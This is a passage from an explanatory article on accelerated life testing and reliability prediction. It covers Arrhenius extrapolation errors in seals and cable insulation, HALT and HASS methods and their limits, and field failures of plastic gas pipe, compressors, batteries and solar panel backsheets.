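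| One crosslinked polyolefin cable insulation | 0.75 | 0.75 | No change found | None |

The estimated life of the EPDM O-ring falls from 55,000 years to about 2,600, and would fall further if the activation energy drops again below 52°C, where the measurements stopped. Both figures are far longer than an O-ring needs to last. The error for chloroprene is smaller but matters more in practice, because 96 years would cover the whole life of a power station and 36 years would not.

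For every material in the table whose activation energy changed, it was lower at lower temperatures, as the earlier calculation for two parallel reactions predicts. Celina, Gillen and Assink review such bends in the Arrhenius plot in *Accelerated aging and lifetime prediction*. They attribute the bends to two competing processes and note that researchers have often not fully quantified the bends.

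The nitrile rubber's carbon dioxide production is chemical evidence of the change. It was equal to about 7% of the oxygen consumed at 96°C but only 1.5% at 23°C, so the reaction that produces carbon dioxide had become less important. This had little effect on the rubber's predicted life, because the overall activation energy fell only from about 0.93 to 0.83 eV. Extrapolation from the oven tests had given a life approaching 100 years at 25°C. At 23°C the rubber consumed about 2.5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> moles of oxygen per gram each second. It becomes seriously brittle after consuming about 7 × 10<sup>−4</sup> moles per gram, which would take nearly 90 years at a constant rate.

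The same figures show a weakness of the method. In a year at 23°C, the nitrile rubber consumes only about 1% of the oxygen that would ruin it. The researchers have to assume that the other 99% would do as much damage per mole as oxygen consumed in an oven. That assumption would have been risky for Durasheeth, because its oxygen measurements covered only the early part of ageing and gave the activation energy for that part, 1.0 eV.

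### Two seals whose ranking reversed

The best test of the oxygen method used two commercial butyl O-rings, one made by Parker and the other by Burke. The Burke seal lost force faster in the ovens but had the higher activation energy, so Arrhenius extrapolation predicted a longer life for it at room temperature. Gillen and colleagues compared this prediction with oxygen measurements down to 25°C, and then with O-rings that had been compressed in field equipment for 16 to 22 years.

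| | Parker | Burke |
|---|---|---|
| Activation energy from ovens (eV) | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| Predicted time to lose half its sealing force at 23°C, from ovens | 63 years | 150 years |
| Same prediction, with oxygen measurements | 50 years | 16 years |
| Permanent deformation after 16 to 22 years in the field | 10% ± 10% | 50% ± 15% |

The oven tests gave a roughly correct prediction for the Parker seal, but the prediction for the Burke seal was wrong by a factor of nine. A buyer who relied on them would have chosen the seal that wore out first. Only the Burke seal's higher activation energy, which made its estimate more sensitive to any change, distinguished the bad prediction from the good one in the oven results.

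The field comparison is approximate because the researchers estimated the average temperature, at 23°C, and measured the O-rings' permanent deformation instead of measuring their force directly. But the difference between 10% and 50% is large enough to confirm which seal lasted longer.

### Insulation that degrades faster when cool

Unlike the seals and jackets, some cable insulation exposed to both heat and gamma radiation in nuclear power plants ages faster at lower temperatures. Engineers call this the inverse temperature effect. Gillen and Bernstein describe three insulations that lost elongation faster at 22°C to 41°C than at higher temperatures under similar radiation.

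A likely cause is the melting of small crystals in the plastic. These insulations are partly crystalline, with chains linking the ordered regions. Radiation damages the chains whether the plastic is warm or cool. When some crystals melt, the chains can move more freely and may rearrange or rejoin in ways that partly offset the damage. In cooler plastic, the crystals hold the chains in place, so the damage accumulates.

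The repair step is still a plausible explanation rather than an established one, but some evidence links the effect to crystals. The insulation Dekoron Elastoset, whose crystals begin to melt at about 40°C, showed the effect clearly, while Anaconda Flameguard, which has almost no crystals, showed little or no sign of it. Jacobson and Celina (2026), in *Use, limitations and possibilities of Arrhenius based extrapolations for LTO studies*, advise against extrapolating through a melting range unless engineers understand how the material's ageing changes there.

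Hot tests usually don't reveal the problem. For two of the three affected insulations, results at 60°C and above seemed to support a smooth model, which predicted that heat alone at 50°C would reduce elongation to 100% in about 340 years for one and 450 for the other. The third already showed the effect at 66°C. When Gillen and Bernstein extrapolated all three from the tests at 22°C to 41°C, with radiation at 0.1 gray per hour, they obtained 46 to 114 years. Part of the gap comes from the radiation, which the longer estimates leave out, but they still call the predictions from hot tests "worthless" for power plants, which typically run below 60°C.

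They criticise a large Japanese study for testing nine insulations only at 80°C, 90°C and 100°C, where it could not have found the effect. They also object to an analysis of Sandia's own data in which Buslik and colleagues removed the low-temperature results as anomalous. Those results were the closest to normal use and may have been the only ones worth keeping. The LED engineers, by contrast, had good reason to discard their harshest condition, since it introduced a failure mode irrelevant to normal use.

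Later experiments at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) suggest that whether the inverse temperature effect appears also depends on which property is measured. *Effects of Temperature on Gamma Radiation Aging of Nuclear Cable Insulation* (Elen, Spencer and colleagues, 2023) describes tests on two insulations irradiated at 26°C, 50°C and 90°C. Crosslinked polyethylene lost elongation faster at lower temperature, but EPDM did not. Colour, mass, density and stiffness showed no inverse effect in either material. Density measurements at Sandia had shown the effect in Dekoron Elastoset, so engineers cannot yet rely on any one of these simpler measurements to detect it.

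In another study, PNNL researchers found no inverse effect in crosslinked polyethylene at 60°C, 90°C and 115°C. That result fits Gillen and Bernstein's warning that the effect may appear only in cooler tests.

Radiation tests also require extrapolating from a high dose rate to a low one. In *Investigation of Inverse Temperature Effects During Thermal-Radiation Aging of Semicrystalline Cable Insulation* (2023), Ni, Sriraman and colleagues used 100 grays per hour, which delivers their full dose of 300,000 grays in about four months. Gillen and Bernstein put typical rates in plants below about 0.3 grays per hour, at which the same dose would take more than a century. Testing at 26°C removes the need to extrapolate in temperature, but the test dose rate is still more than 300 times the typical rate in plants.

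The effect could also make inspections less reliable, because plant staff often assume that a cable's outer jacket will deteriorate before the insulation inside it and so give a warning. Gillen and Bernstein estimate that, at 40°C and 0.6 grays per hour, a common type of jacket would take about 40 years to fall to 100% elongation, while an affected insulation could do so in 25 to 30. Most cables receive less radiation than this. Over 40 years, 0.6 grays per hour adds up to about 210,000 grays, slightly more than the 100,000 to 200,000 that the two researchers give as the maximum for most cables.

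### The cost of waiting

The main drawback of a decades-long test is the delay. Sandia's chloroprene samples needed little more than shelf space, but the last result came 23.6 years after the start. By then, a nuclear cable installed when the test began would have been through more than half of the 40-year life for which manufacturers traditionally qualify such cables.

The result also applied to only one formulation. At 80°C, that jacket took 115 days to fall to 50% elongation, while another maker's chloroprene jacket took about 420 days. Gillen and Bernstein compared both with chloroprene that had spent up to 25 years at 44°C in a nuclear plant. They concluded that chloroprene jackets generally age poorly, but that durability varies with the formulation. A manufacturer that changes its formulation therefore cannot assume the old result still applies.

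Shorter tests can detect a change of mechanism if it begins at a high enough temperature. A five-year test at 70°C helped reveal the bend near 100°C in chlorosulfonated polyethylene, and the nylon study took up to five and a half years. A change that began at 40°C would take much longer to appear in a mechanical test.

Engineers can save some of that time by starting with material that is already old. In what Gillen and Bernstein call the wear-out approach, engineers take samples that have aged for a known period at a low temperature and age them in a hotter oven until they fail. The sooner a sample fails in the oven, the more of its life it had already used. If the chemistry is the same at both temperatures, a plot of time at the low temperature against time to failure in the oven should be a straight line.

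New samples of Dekoron Elastoset insulation changed little in density for about 50 days at 148°C, then rapidly became denser and soon lost their strength. Other samples were first aged at 109°C for up to 1,000 days, and the longer they had spent there, the less time they lasted at 148°C. A plot of time lasted at 148°C against time spent at 109°C was roughly a straight line. Extrapolated, it reached zero at 1,240 days, consistent with the life that elongation tests had given at 109°C.

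At 99°C, the researchers predicted a life of 2,570 days using samples up to 1,250 days old, when the material was about halfway to failure. The density test needs only a small piece and does not destroy it, so plant operators could use insulation from the ends of cables, where installers have already stripped back the jacket. They would also need to know the temperature and radiation at that spot over the cable's life, and Gillen and Bernstein list better measurements of those conditions among the most important work still to do.

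## Highly accelerated tests that look for weaknesses

Engineers who have to approve a design within months cannot wait years for samples to age. Highly accelerated tests usually expose weak points within days. Because these tests do not estimate how long the product will last, they need no acceleration factor, but engineers must judge whether a failure at −70°C or under violent shaking would ever happen in customer use.

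### The steps of a HALT

In *HALT and HASS* (2008), Hobbs writes that he coined the name "highly accelerated life test" in 1988, after calling the method "design ruggedization" for 18 years. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Product Accelerated Testing* (2023), which reproduces a 2013 IEC standard, the word "life" was a mistake, and the standard uses "highly accelerated limit test" instead. The IEC kept that name in its own 2023 edition.

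In the traditional sequence, engineers cool a working prototype in steps, heat it in steps, and then switch it rapidly between hot and cold. They then shake it, first alone and then combined with temperature cycling. At each step they let the unit settle and check its functions. When it stops working, they reduce the stress. If the unit recovers, they have found its operating limit. They then raise the stress further until they reach the destruct limit, where the unit no longer recovers. A cracked joint may still conduct when nothing moves, so they also shake the unit gently while checking it.

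After each failure, the engineers look for the cause and, where they can, repair or reinforce the weak part so that the test can continue to the next weakness. They may blow cool air on a fragile component or move it outside the chamber on longer wires. They stop at a stress level chosen in advance, which should be below the point where the materials would change. Once the designers have improved the product, the engineers test it again.

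The Bureau of Indian Standards recommends using 7 to 10 prototypes, one for each of the five kinds of stress plus a few spares, and says testing typically takes three days. One of its examples is a power converter for an aeroplane.

| Stress | Result |
|---|---|
| Cold | Start-up became unstable at −70°C; operating limit at −76°C |
| Heat | Shut down at 125°C |
| Rapid cycling, −70°C to 125°C | No weakness in more than 20 cycles |
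| Vibration, 30 to 60 g | A loose screw and a failed hand-soldered joint |
| Cycling and vibration combined | Three components fell off the circuit board |

The engineers never found a destruct limit for heat or cold. The shutdown at 125°C came from a protective setting in the software, and they accepted the unstable cold start as a limit of the technology. They acted on the screw, which needed adhesive, and on the soldering. Components fell off only in the combined test, although the converter had already been through each stress separately.

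### Screening production units

A highly accelerated stress screen (HASS) applies a shorter, usually milder version of these stresses to production units. HALT destroys prototypes, but units that pass HASS go to customers, so the screen has to make flawed units fail without wearing out the rest. Engineers therefore run HALT first to learn how much stress a sound unit can withstand.

Recommended margins differ. The Bureau of Indian Standards suggests staying 5°C inside the operating limits and 2 g below the vibration limit, for three minutes to an hour. CALCE's *Explanation of the Stress Tests*, from a reliability centre at the University of Maryland, gives 80% to 85% of the operating temperature limits. For the aeroplane converter, the first rule would allow 120°C and the second only 100°C to 106°C.

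Hobbs sometimes screens beyond the operating limit, where the unit cannot work. He then needs a second, gentler screen to find what the first one broke. In one experiment, 13 units with cracked solder joints each malfunctioned only at a particular combination of temperature and vibration, which was different for every unit, so an ordinary bench check could have passed all 13.

Every screen uses up some of a product's life. To check that it doesn't use too much, engineers can put one unit through the screen ten times. If the unit still works, and if damage adds up evenly, a single screen uses at most a tenth of that unit's life. But one survivor is weak evidence about other units, as the earlier calculations for tests without failures imply. The check also goes out of date when the product changes. Hobbs's *Pitfalls to Avoid in HALT and HASS* describes companies that kept using an old screen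 after their products had become weaker. In two cases, nearly every unit failed during the warranty period.

### The argument for unrealistic stress

Hobbs is willing to use stresses that never occur in service "if they generate real world failure modes". A solder joint with a void might crack after years of daily warming and cooling, or after a few minutes on a shaker. Either way, the remedy is to stop making joints with voids. He therefore tells engineers to concentrate on the failure mode, not the stress that exposed it. Testers of AI models similarly use contrived prompts to look for faults. In qualification tests, by contrast, Hobbs says engineers try to pass the test and dismiss any failure as the result of overstress.

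His calculation for metal fatigue shows why a flaw should break first. He takes the damage D from n cycles of mechanical stress σ to be

D ≈ nσ<sup>β</sup>,

where β is between 8 and 12 for most materials under many cycles of low stress. Suppose a void doubles the stress around it. Damage there accumulates 2<sup>β</sup> times as fast as in sound metal, or 1,024 times as fast if β is 10. By the time the flawed spot breaks, the sound metal has used only about 0.1% of its life.

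The result depends heavily on how much the flaw concentrates the stress.

| Stress at the flaw, relative to sound metal | Relative speed of damage (β = 8) | Relative speed (β = 10) | Relative speed (β = 12) | Life used in sound metal when the flaw breaks (β = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 4.3 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 16% |
| 1.5 times | 26 | 58 | 130 | 1.7% |
| 2 times | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 0.1% |

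The number of cycles and the overall stress cancel out of this comparison, so the ratio is the same under gentle and violent vibration. Hobbs therefore does not need an acceleration factor. He only needs the weakest point in the test to also be the weakest point in service. The test is quick because, by the same formula with β at 10, doubling the vibration does as much damage in one minute as the original level does in 17 hours.

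However, the exponents of 8 to 12 apply to vibration, and Hobbs writes that rapid temperature cycling causes a different kind of fatigue, with few cycles and high stress. For solder under temperature cycling, Blish and Durrant's exponent was only 1 to 3. If damage at a flaw follows the same rule, doubling the local strain would speed it up only two to eight times, and breaking the flaw could use up an eighth to a half of the sound joints' life. That hardly matters in HALT, where the prototypes are expendable, but it could ruin units in a screen.

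The formula also assumes that damage adds up the same way whatever order the stresses come in. Thomas notes that this assumption, known as Miner's rule, is inadequate for metal fatigue because the order matters.

More generally, the cancellation works only when both weak points fail by the same mechanism. If a product has a solder joint that may crack and a metal track that may corrode, shaking it doesn't show which will fail first in service. Engineers usually restrict HALT to temperature and vibration because humidity takes too long to act, according to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of US defence systems. A product could therefore come through HALT with wide margins and still corrode within a few years.

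### Hobbs's cases

In the most informative of Hobbs's cases, he ran HALT on four units for a few weeks, but the designers dismissed the failures as irrelevant and changed nothing. They then ran 12 units day and night for 16 weeks under normal conditions, about 32,000 unit-hours in all. HALT had already found 97% of the problems that this longer test revealed. It missed only one, which implies a total of about 33. It missed that one because a technician had been greasing a lead screw every evening without telling Hobbs.

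Since the design stayed the same, the comparison is fairly direct, but it is between HALT and another laboratory test, not between HALT and service. Hobbs also does not say how many failures appeared in HALT but never in the longer test. A test violent enough to break every part would also score well on his measure.

His most striking figures come from 1983. Several HALTs on an electromechanical product exposed 340 design and process problems, and engineers removed all of them before production. The mean time between failures rose about 1,000-fold, to 55 years. It must have started at about 20 days, so the comparison is with an early prototype too unreliable to sell. Ordinary debugging would also have removed some of the 340 problems, but we can't tell how many without a similar product developed by other methods. The product still wore out after five years, so the 55 years describes only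 how rarely it failed before then. At that rate, about 9% of units would have had a failure within five years.

Some of the other cases began with failures in the field. Three pieces of aircraft equipment had failed repeatedly, and the manufacturer had tried for years to reproduce the faults. A three-hour demonstration in 1991 reproduced all three. Two appeared at temperatures slightly beyond the specification, and the third after ten minutes of vibration at four times the specified level. This is good evidence that overstress can produce failures that occur in the field, but Hobbs does not describe demonstrations in which it failed to do so.

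The nearest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Thermo King, which makes cooling equipment for trucks. It used HALT in one development programme but not in another. The programme without HALT took twice as long to reach production and cost about twice as much, counting both engineering and field failures. Because there was only one programme of each kind, differences between the products or the teams could explain much of the gap.

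Hobbs sold training and consulting in these methods, and he reports no control groups. He explains the lack of published results by saying that successful companies keep quiet to protect their advantage. Thomas quotes the same explanation from Harry McLean, another advocate, but finds it somewhat surprising that so few examples have been published. Secrecy may well be part of the reason, but it would hide disappointing results just as effectively as good ones.

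The Bureau of Indian Standards gives an example that does not come from Hobbs, a diagnostic device for hospitals. HALT found nine of the device's ten leading field failures, and the tenth was in a part that the engineers had not put in the chamber. Like the 97% figure, this measures the share of real failures that the test caught. The engineers recorded more than a dozen malfunctions during HALT, but the Bureau does not report how many of them ever occurred in a hospital.

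### Failures that no customer would see

Hobbs claims that almost everything HALT finds will eventually appear in the field, but the National Research Council describes HALT as a test that induces failures "unlikely to occur under normal operating conditions". Neither supports this with a count. The Bureau of Indian Standards lists irrelevant failures as the first disadvantage and over-design as the second.

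The best-known counterexample is Nelson's television transformer, whose redesign removed a failure that no unit in service ever had. If 200,000 units of the old design were in service, probably fewer than 15 per million would fail that way over a similar period. Nelson's case is also hard to reconcile with another of Hobbs's claims, that HALT should find nothing in a mature product. Hobbs advises companies to demonstrate the method on a product with known problems, which makes success more likely but cannot show how often the test would lead a company to reject a good design.

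The usual reply is that the redesign was the mistake, not the test. Thomas writes that engineers must find the root cause of each HALT failure and judge whether it could occur in actual use. Hobbs also accepts that they don't have to fix everything they find.

To make that judgement, engineers first have to establish what broke and why. The engineers testing the hospital device left the causes of several malfunctions for later analysis and marked others with a question mark. They could not find the fault that made the output unstable at −20°C, although they had seen similar problems in production at 10°C. Small components can burn so badly that nobody can tell how they failed.

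Engineers then have to decide whether the same failure could ever occur in service. They can't determine this with a microscope, because it depends on the loads that customers impose and on how much the product's strength varies. Engineers have made mistakes in both directions. The transformer's engineer took an irrelevant failure seriously, and the designers in Hobbs's 97% case dismissed failures that later appeared under normal conditions. Neither Hobbs nor Thomas estimates how often such judgements are right.

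Once engineers have removed a weakness, they also usually can't find out whether it would have caused failures in service. The transformer was informative because so many units of the old design were already in use, and the 97% case was informative because the designers refused to make changes. Engineers could get similar evidence by running HALT on older products whose field records they already have.

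There are still good reasons to fix a doubtful weakness. Prototypes often come from a carefully supervised line, and later units may be weaker. If strength and load both follow a bell curve, the chance that a unit's load exceeds its strength is

Φ[−(μ<sub>S</sub> − μ<sub>L</sub>) / √(σ<sub>S</sub>² + σ<sub>L</sub>²)],

where μ<sub>S</sub> and σ<sub>S</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of strength, μ<sub>L</sub> and σ<sub>L</sub> are those of the load, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose vibration in service averages 10 g with a standard deviation of 2 g, and prototypes fail at 30 g on average with a standard deviation of 3 g. The chance of failure is about 1 in 70 million. If mass production lowers the average strength to 20 g, it rises to about 1 in 360. Had the designers first raised the prototypes' strength to 40 g, the weaker units would still average 30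 g.

Cost can also be a reason to fix the weaknesses these tests find. Hobbs reports that in the 1990s, a weakness that Hewlett-Packard ignored in a similar overstress test typically led to $10 million in field failures. If a relevant weakness costs that much, a $50,000 redesign breaks even when only 1 in 200 of the weaknesses found would have reached customers. This argument works best for cheap changes that carry no risk of their own. In one case Hobbs describes, engineers added cooling fans to make a product more reliable, but vibration from the fans caused more failures, and the engineers responded by adding more fans. He solved the problem by going back to one fan and cleaning it occasionally.

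### Whether HALT can measure reliability

Advocates of HALT disagree about whether it can measure reliability. Thomas quotes Hobbs's textbook, which states that the methods are meant to improve reliability, "not to determine what the reliability is". McLean wrote in 2009 that engineers can calculate a reliability number from HALT. He reported an excellent correlation with field results and promised to put the estimator on a website, but he gave few details beyond a reference to patents. Thomas searched for the patents and found three that might be relevant.

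Others shared McLean's hope for such a method. *Life Estimating Techniques for Failure Mode Identification Testing Methods* (2002), a paper for an automotive engineering congress, reports that many experts expected these tests to eventually make life predictions possible. It also describes several methods that had successfully related test results to field life.

Most statisticians reject using HALT to predict product life. Nelson left it out of his bibliography of accelerated test plans because it does not yield estimates of life, and Meeker and colleagues list predicting life from a HALT as a pitfall. In HALT, engineers apply several stresses in turn to the same few units, often repairing them along the way. So even before the engineers change the design, they have no set of failure times at a known stress to extrapolate from.

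A large margin does not by itself establish the chance of failure. In the vibration example, that chance was 1 in 70 million when strength had a standard deviation of 3 g. With 8 g it would be 1 in 130, even though the average prototype would still fail at three times the average load. Testing four prototypes could not distinguish between these cases, because a measured standard deviation of 3 g would give a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 11 g for the true value. An article in Circuits Assembly describes the safety margins from HALT as large but "actually, unknown". Even a correct estimate of the chance of failure would apply only to new units, because the formula ignores any strength they lose with age.

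The equipment adds further uncertainty. Hobbs acknowledges that vibration varies widely across the surface of a typical HALT table and sees no need to make it uniform. With β at 10, a part that shakes 20% harder than its neighbour accumulates damage six times as fast. Shakers that work by repeated impacts produce peaks of about ten times the average level, while conventional shakers usually stop at about three times. Tests at two laboratories could therefore do very different amounts of damage at the same reported vibration level.

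HALT can still find weak points. Electronic Design's *Understanding the Role Precision Plays in HALT* explains that a repeat test, typically on three to five units, should reproduce the failure mode, but not necessarily at the same stress. To estimate life, the stress would have to be reproducible too.

McLean's correlation is possible in principle. A company with HALT limits and field failure rates for dozens of similar products could look for a relation between them without a physical model. The relation would apply only to products, customers and test equipment like those in the records. The National Research Council recommended that the US Defense Department build a database combining contractors' test results with its own tests and records from field use. It also wanted contractors to hand over their HALT records, including the stresses applied, the failures found and the design changes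 that followed. These records would let outsiders check McLean's claim and could also show how many of the failures found in HALT ever occur in service.

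## What happened in service to products that had been tested

Companies seldom publish a product's service record alongside its test results, so outsiders usually learn how a prediction turned out only after an accident or an expensive recall. Plastic gas pipe is the most fully documented case, because US accident investigators read the laboratory notebooks.

### Plastic gas pipe

US gas companies had about 9,200 miles of plastic pipe in 1965 and more than 500,000 by the end of 1996. When they began laying it, nobody knew from experience how long it would last underground. *Brittle-Like Cracking in Plastic Pipe for Gas Service* (1998), a special investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how the industry estimated the pipe's strength.

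In January 1963 a trade group, soon renamed the Plastics Pipe Institute (PPI), issued a standard procedure for rating the long-term strength of plastic pipe materials. Manufacturers put pipe samples under pressure at 73°F (23°C) and recorded how long each took to burst. At the highest pressures some burst within 10 hours, and at least one sample had to last 10,000 hours, a little over a year. The manufacturers plotted the stress in the pipe wall against the time to failure, both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a straight line. They extended the line to 100,000 hours, about 11 years, and read off the stress the pipe should withstand for that long. The PPI rounded this stress to a standard rating, so any material whose extrapolated stress fell between 1,200 and 1,520 pounds per square inch (psi) received a rating of 1,250 psi.

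A straight line on those scales represents the inverse power law. The PPI also checked that the results did not scatter too much or depart from the line within 10,000 hours. The extrapolation was only tenfold in time, about the largest acceleration factor Evans thought reasonable.

Polyethylene pipe failed in two ways. In short tests at high pressure, it ballooned and tore, which engineers call ductile failure. In longer tests at lower pressure, some pipes developed a narrow slit with little visible stretching, because a small crack had grown slowly through the wall. The procedure treated both kinds of failure as points on the same line, which was a mistake because the stress a pipe can withstand falls much faster with time once slits become the main kind of failure. In some materials, this faster decline began before 100,000 hours.

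Suppose a pipe can withstand 1,620 psi for 10,000 hours. Its strength falls by 10% for every tenfold increase in time while failures are ductile, and by 40% after 20,000 hours, when pipes start to fail through slits instead. The results of a 10,000-hour test would fall on a perfectly straight line. Extending that line to 100,000 hours gives a strength of about 1,460 psi, but the true strength is about 1,100 psi, a quarter lower. The error in predicted lifetime is far larger.

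Gas companies ran their pipe well below its rated strength. The design factor in the federal rules was 0.32 in 1998, so a pipe rated at 1,250 psi could carry a stress of 400 psi from gas pressure. The table shows how long this pipe would last at that stress, and at points where an outside load doubled or tripled the stress.

| Stress in the pipe wall | Life predicted by the straight line | Life once slits are included |
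|---|---|---|
| 400 psi (gas pressure alone) | Trillions of years | 1,100 years |
| 800 psi | 5.7 million years | 48 years |
| 1,200 psi | 800 years | 8 years |

The example simplifies how an outside load acts on a pipe, but it matches the pattern of failures in service. Gas pressure alone rarely caused failures. Pipes usually cracked where a rock pressed on them, the soil had settled, or a connection had bent. Designers had largely ignored such loads because they expected plastic to stretch and spread the stress, as steel and copper do. That belief also came from short tests, in which plastic stretched a great deal before it broke.

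In October 1994, gas from a half-inch pipe exploded in Waterloo, Iowa, killing six people and injuring seven. The pipe dated from 1970 and had cracked where it joined a steel main. In San Juan, Puerto Rico, 33 people died in 1996 after a pipe made in 1982 cracked at a plastic fitting. The National Transportation Safety Board listed more than a dozen other accidents since 1971 that involved similar cracks.

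### How engineers found the cracking

Some engineers had doubted the straight line from the beginning. The Safety Board credits S. A. Mruk with one of the first US papers to suggest a downturn in strength, published in the same month as the PPI procedure. By the early 1980s, the industry had confirmed the downturn by testing pipe at higher temperatures. Raising the pressure had mainly made ductile failures happen sooner, so pipes burst before slow cracks could grow through them. Heating the pipe at a lower pressure made the slits appear within a practical time.

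In 1985 Mruk used high-temperature tests to predict which of six pipe materials would stay on the straight line for 100,000 hours at 73°F. Those predicted to do so had good service records of up to 20 years, while the others had poor or questionable ones. The sample was small, but the predictions were compared with pipe in the ground rather than with another laboratory test.

One gas company, Minnegasco in Minneapolis, had acted on a high-temperature test much earlier. It tested pipe at 100°F (38°C) as well as 73°F, and continued the tests past the required 1,000 hours until the samples failed. In March 1972 it rejected all pipe made from the Union Carbide resin later involved at Waterloo, partly because samples could not consistently last 1,000 hours at 100°F. The Iowa company had installed the Waterloo pipe the year before. It had no testing programme of its own and had relied on the seller's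 assurances that the pipe, sold as Century, met industry standards.

The Safety Board also found that Union Carbide had omitted unfavourable results when it applied for a PPI listing for a similar black resin. The employee in charge believed he could discard results he thought unrepresentative, and the company later argued that they might have been invalid. Union Carbide had also begun selling the gas-pipe resin with fewer test results than the procedure required. Better reporting would probably not have prevented the mistake, because the results still supported the gas-pipe resin's rating when the company later completed the required tests. The company's notebooks showed an early change from ductile to slit failure, which the procedure did not take into account.

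Midwest Gas, which ran the Waterloo system in 1994, kept leak records that were poorly suited to detecting problems with one manufacturer's pipe. One database covered almost every leak and recorded whether the pipe was plastic, but not who made it, and plastic pipe as a whole looked about as reliable as pipe made of other materials. A second database recorded the manufacturer but missed many leaks. After the explosion, the company spent several months matching leaks to purchase records and found that Century pipe had failed significantly more often than its other plastic pipe. The company's successor had replaced all known Century pipe by the end of 1997.

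The Safety Board judged the federal accident data insufficient for assessing plastic pipe over the long term, so it asked gas companies directly. Four large ones had usable figures, and for three of them brittle-like cracking was the second most common cause of failure in plastic pipe. One had at least 77 such failures in 1996. Nobody knew how much of each type of pipe was still in the ground, so failure rates can't be calculated from these figures. Several companies reported no such cracks in their modern polyethylene pipe.

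*Potential Failures Due to Brittle-Like Cracking of Older Plastic Pipe*, an advisory bulletin from the regulator, RSPA, warned pipeline operators about the older material in general. A separate notice from the Office of Pipeline Safety told operators with Century pipe to check it for leaks more often and to replace any that was badly installed or in a damaging environment. The PPI and other standards bodies had begun tightening their rules in the 1980s, but the changes did not apply to pipe already underground.

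### A compressor and a battery that passed their tests

Unlike the pipe makers, General Electric had no failures to plot when it ended its year of tests on the refrigerator compressor mentioned earlier. According to Meeker (2021), in *Achieving Product Reliability*, GE was losing market share in the early 1980s, and between 1983 and 1986 it designed, tested and began producing a cheaper rotary compressor. More than a million were in service by 1987. The first failed after a year and a half, and virtually all would eventually have failed too early. GE replaced every one it could find, at a cost of more than $450 million.

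Meeker does not say which part failed. O'Boyle, reporting on the case in *The Wall Street Journal* in 1990, blamed two small powdered-metal parts that wore out too quickly. He also reported that technicians who opened compressors after testing had seen worn bearings and signs of overheating, but that their managers discounted this. If so, the test had produced evidence of the problem, even though every compressor was still running. Priest and Sanchez describe what is evidently the same project as rushed, with powder-metal parts that the company had never made before.

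The units tested may also have differed from those sold. *Cold Competition* (Magaziner and Patinkin, 1989) reports that nobody had ever mass-produced anything to such fine tolerances. The moving parts of a carefully built early compressor could have fit together better, and so worn less, than those of one from a production line making thousands a day. Published accounts don't settle how much this contributed.

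If a year of testing had represented many years of the wear that later ruined nearly every compressor, some of the test units should have failed, but none did. So either the test did not speed up that wear by much, or the tested compressors were better than the ones customers bought.

Meeker gives a similar example from AT&T, which introduced a new type of lead-acid battery in 1972. An accelerated test had predicted a life of 70 years. The company installed hundreds of thousands of the batteries during the 1970s, but problems began in 1978 and it had to replace a large proportion of them. That many replacements rule out the possibility that most of the batteries were sound and only a few faulty ones failed early. Meeker doesn't give the failure mechanism or the test conditions, so the example doesn't show why the prediction was so badly wrong.

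### Solar panels that cracked outdoors

The backsheet of a solar panel is a layered plastic film that protects the rear of the panel and insulates it electrically. One early design, called AAA, had outer layers of polyamide, the family of plastics that includes nylon. pv magazine's *Casting light on backsheet degradation* (2020) reports that panels made in 2010–12 mostly used polyamide-based backsheets. Many of these backsheets later cracked outdoors.

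*Correlation of Advanced Accelerated Stress Testing with Polyamide-Based Photovoltaic Backsheet Field-Failures*, by researchers at several US national laboratories, explains that conventional accelerated tests did not reveal the cracking because they lacked the right combination or sequence of stresses. The research that pv magazine covered attributes the cracks to chemical degradation and increased crystallinity in the plastic, combined with repeated strain on the film as the panel's materials expanded and contracted with changes in temperature.

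This helps explain how a panel could pass separate tests. A new backsheet is flexible enough to survive many temperature cycles. A backsheet exposed only to ultraviolet light and damp heat may be brittle, but it is unlikely to crack until something pulls on it. The usual method of measuring an acceleration factor for each stress and multiplying them would not help, because neither test produces the failure.

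Tracy describes a field inspection that gives an unusually clear comparison of materials. The panels came from one manufacturer, which had used four different backsheets under the same model number and mixed their serial numbers.

| Main backsheet material | Capacity | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| Polyamide | 6 MW | All cracked along the metal ribbons that carry current; several had burned through |
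| Polyester (PET) | 3 MW | Inner layer cracked in all; about 5% had severe corrosion of the ribbons |
| Polyvinylidene fluoride (PVDF) | 1.5 MW | Outer layer cracked in all and then peeled |
| Polyvinyl fluoride (PVF) | 1.5 MW | No defects |

The panels were the same model from the same manufacturer, so differences in panel design or installation are unlikely to explain the pattern, although other materials in the panels may have varied. The owner replaced every panel, including those with sound backsheets. The case also shows a weakness in certifying panels by model number, since the buyer could not tell from the number which backsheet a panel contained.

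Researchers have since built tests to reproduce these failures. pv magazine's *Putting polyvinylidene-fluoride backsheets to the test* (2022) describes a sequence from the chemical company DuPont that exposes panels to repeated heat, humidity and ultraviolet light. DuPont and outside scientists later developed combined-accelerated stress testing (C-AST), which applies several stresses at once and can imitate a desert or a humid tropical climate. DuPont has sold PVF film for backsheets, so it has a commercial interest in tests that other materials fail. Independent results would be useful for that reason, but DuPont's interest is no reason to doubt that the other backsheets cracked.

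C-AST's designers try to avoid unrealistic failures by taking its conditions from the upper end of weather records. Bellini, in a presentation from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, calls it "like a bad day, everyday". After a total of 4.5 months in the tropical version, the AAA backsheet cracked over the metal ribbons behind the solar cells, where polyamide backsheets had also cracked in the field. The laboratory's researchers also examined the material with microscopes and infrared spectroscopy, because finding the same chemical changes in tested and fielded backsheets would be stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than finding similar cracks.

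However, the researchers knew what they were looking for and could adjust the test until the cracks appeared. Predicting the performance of a backsheet with no service history is a better trial of C-AST. In one such test, a newer polyamide backsheet outlasted both AAA and some PVDF designs but eventually cracked through. Checking that ranking will take years outdoors. Test time also can't simply be converted to service life, because 4.5 months of constant simulated bad weather may speed up the chemical damage and the mechanical strain by different amounts.

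### Disk drives by the hundred thousand

All of these cases became known because something went wrong. They show how a test can mislead, but not how often, because products that last as long as predicted do not lead to accident reports. Estimating how often predictions fail requires records from whole populations of products, including those that worked.

Disk drives are a good subject because large computing centres run thousands of them and record when they replace each one. Manufacturers usually state a mean time to failure of a million hours or more. A million hours is 114 years, but like the 55 years in Hobbs's case, the figure describes how rarely units fail before they wear out, not how long they last. A year has 8,760 hours, so a mean of 1,000,000 hours implies that 0.88% of drives will fail each year.

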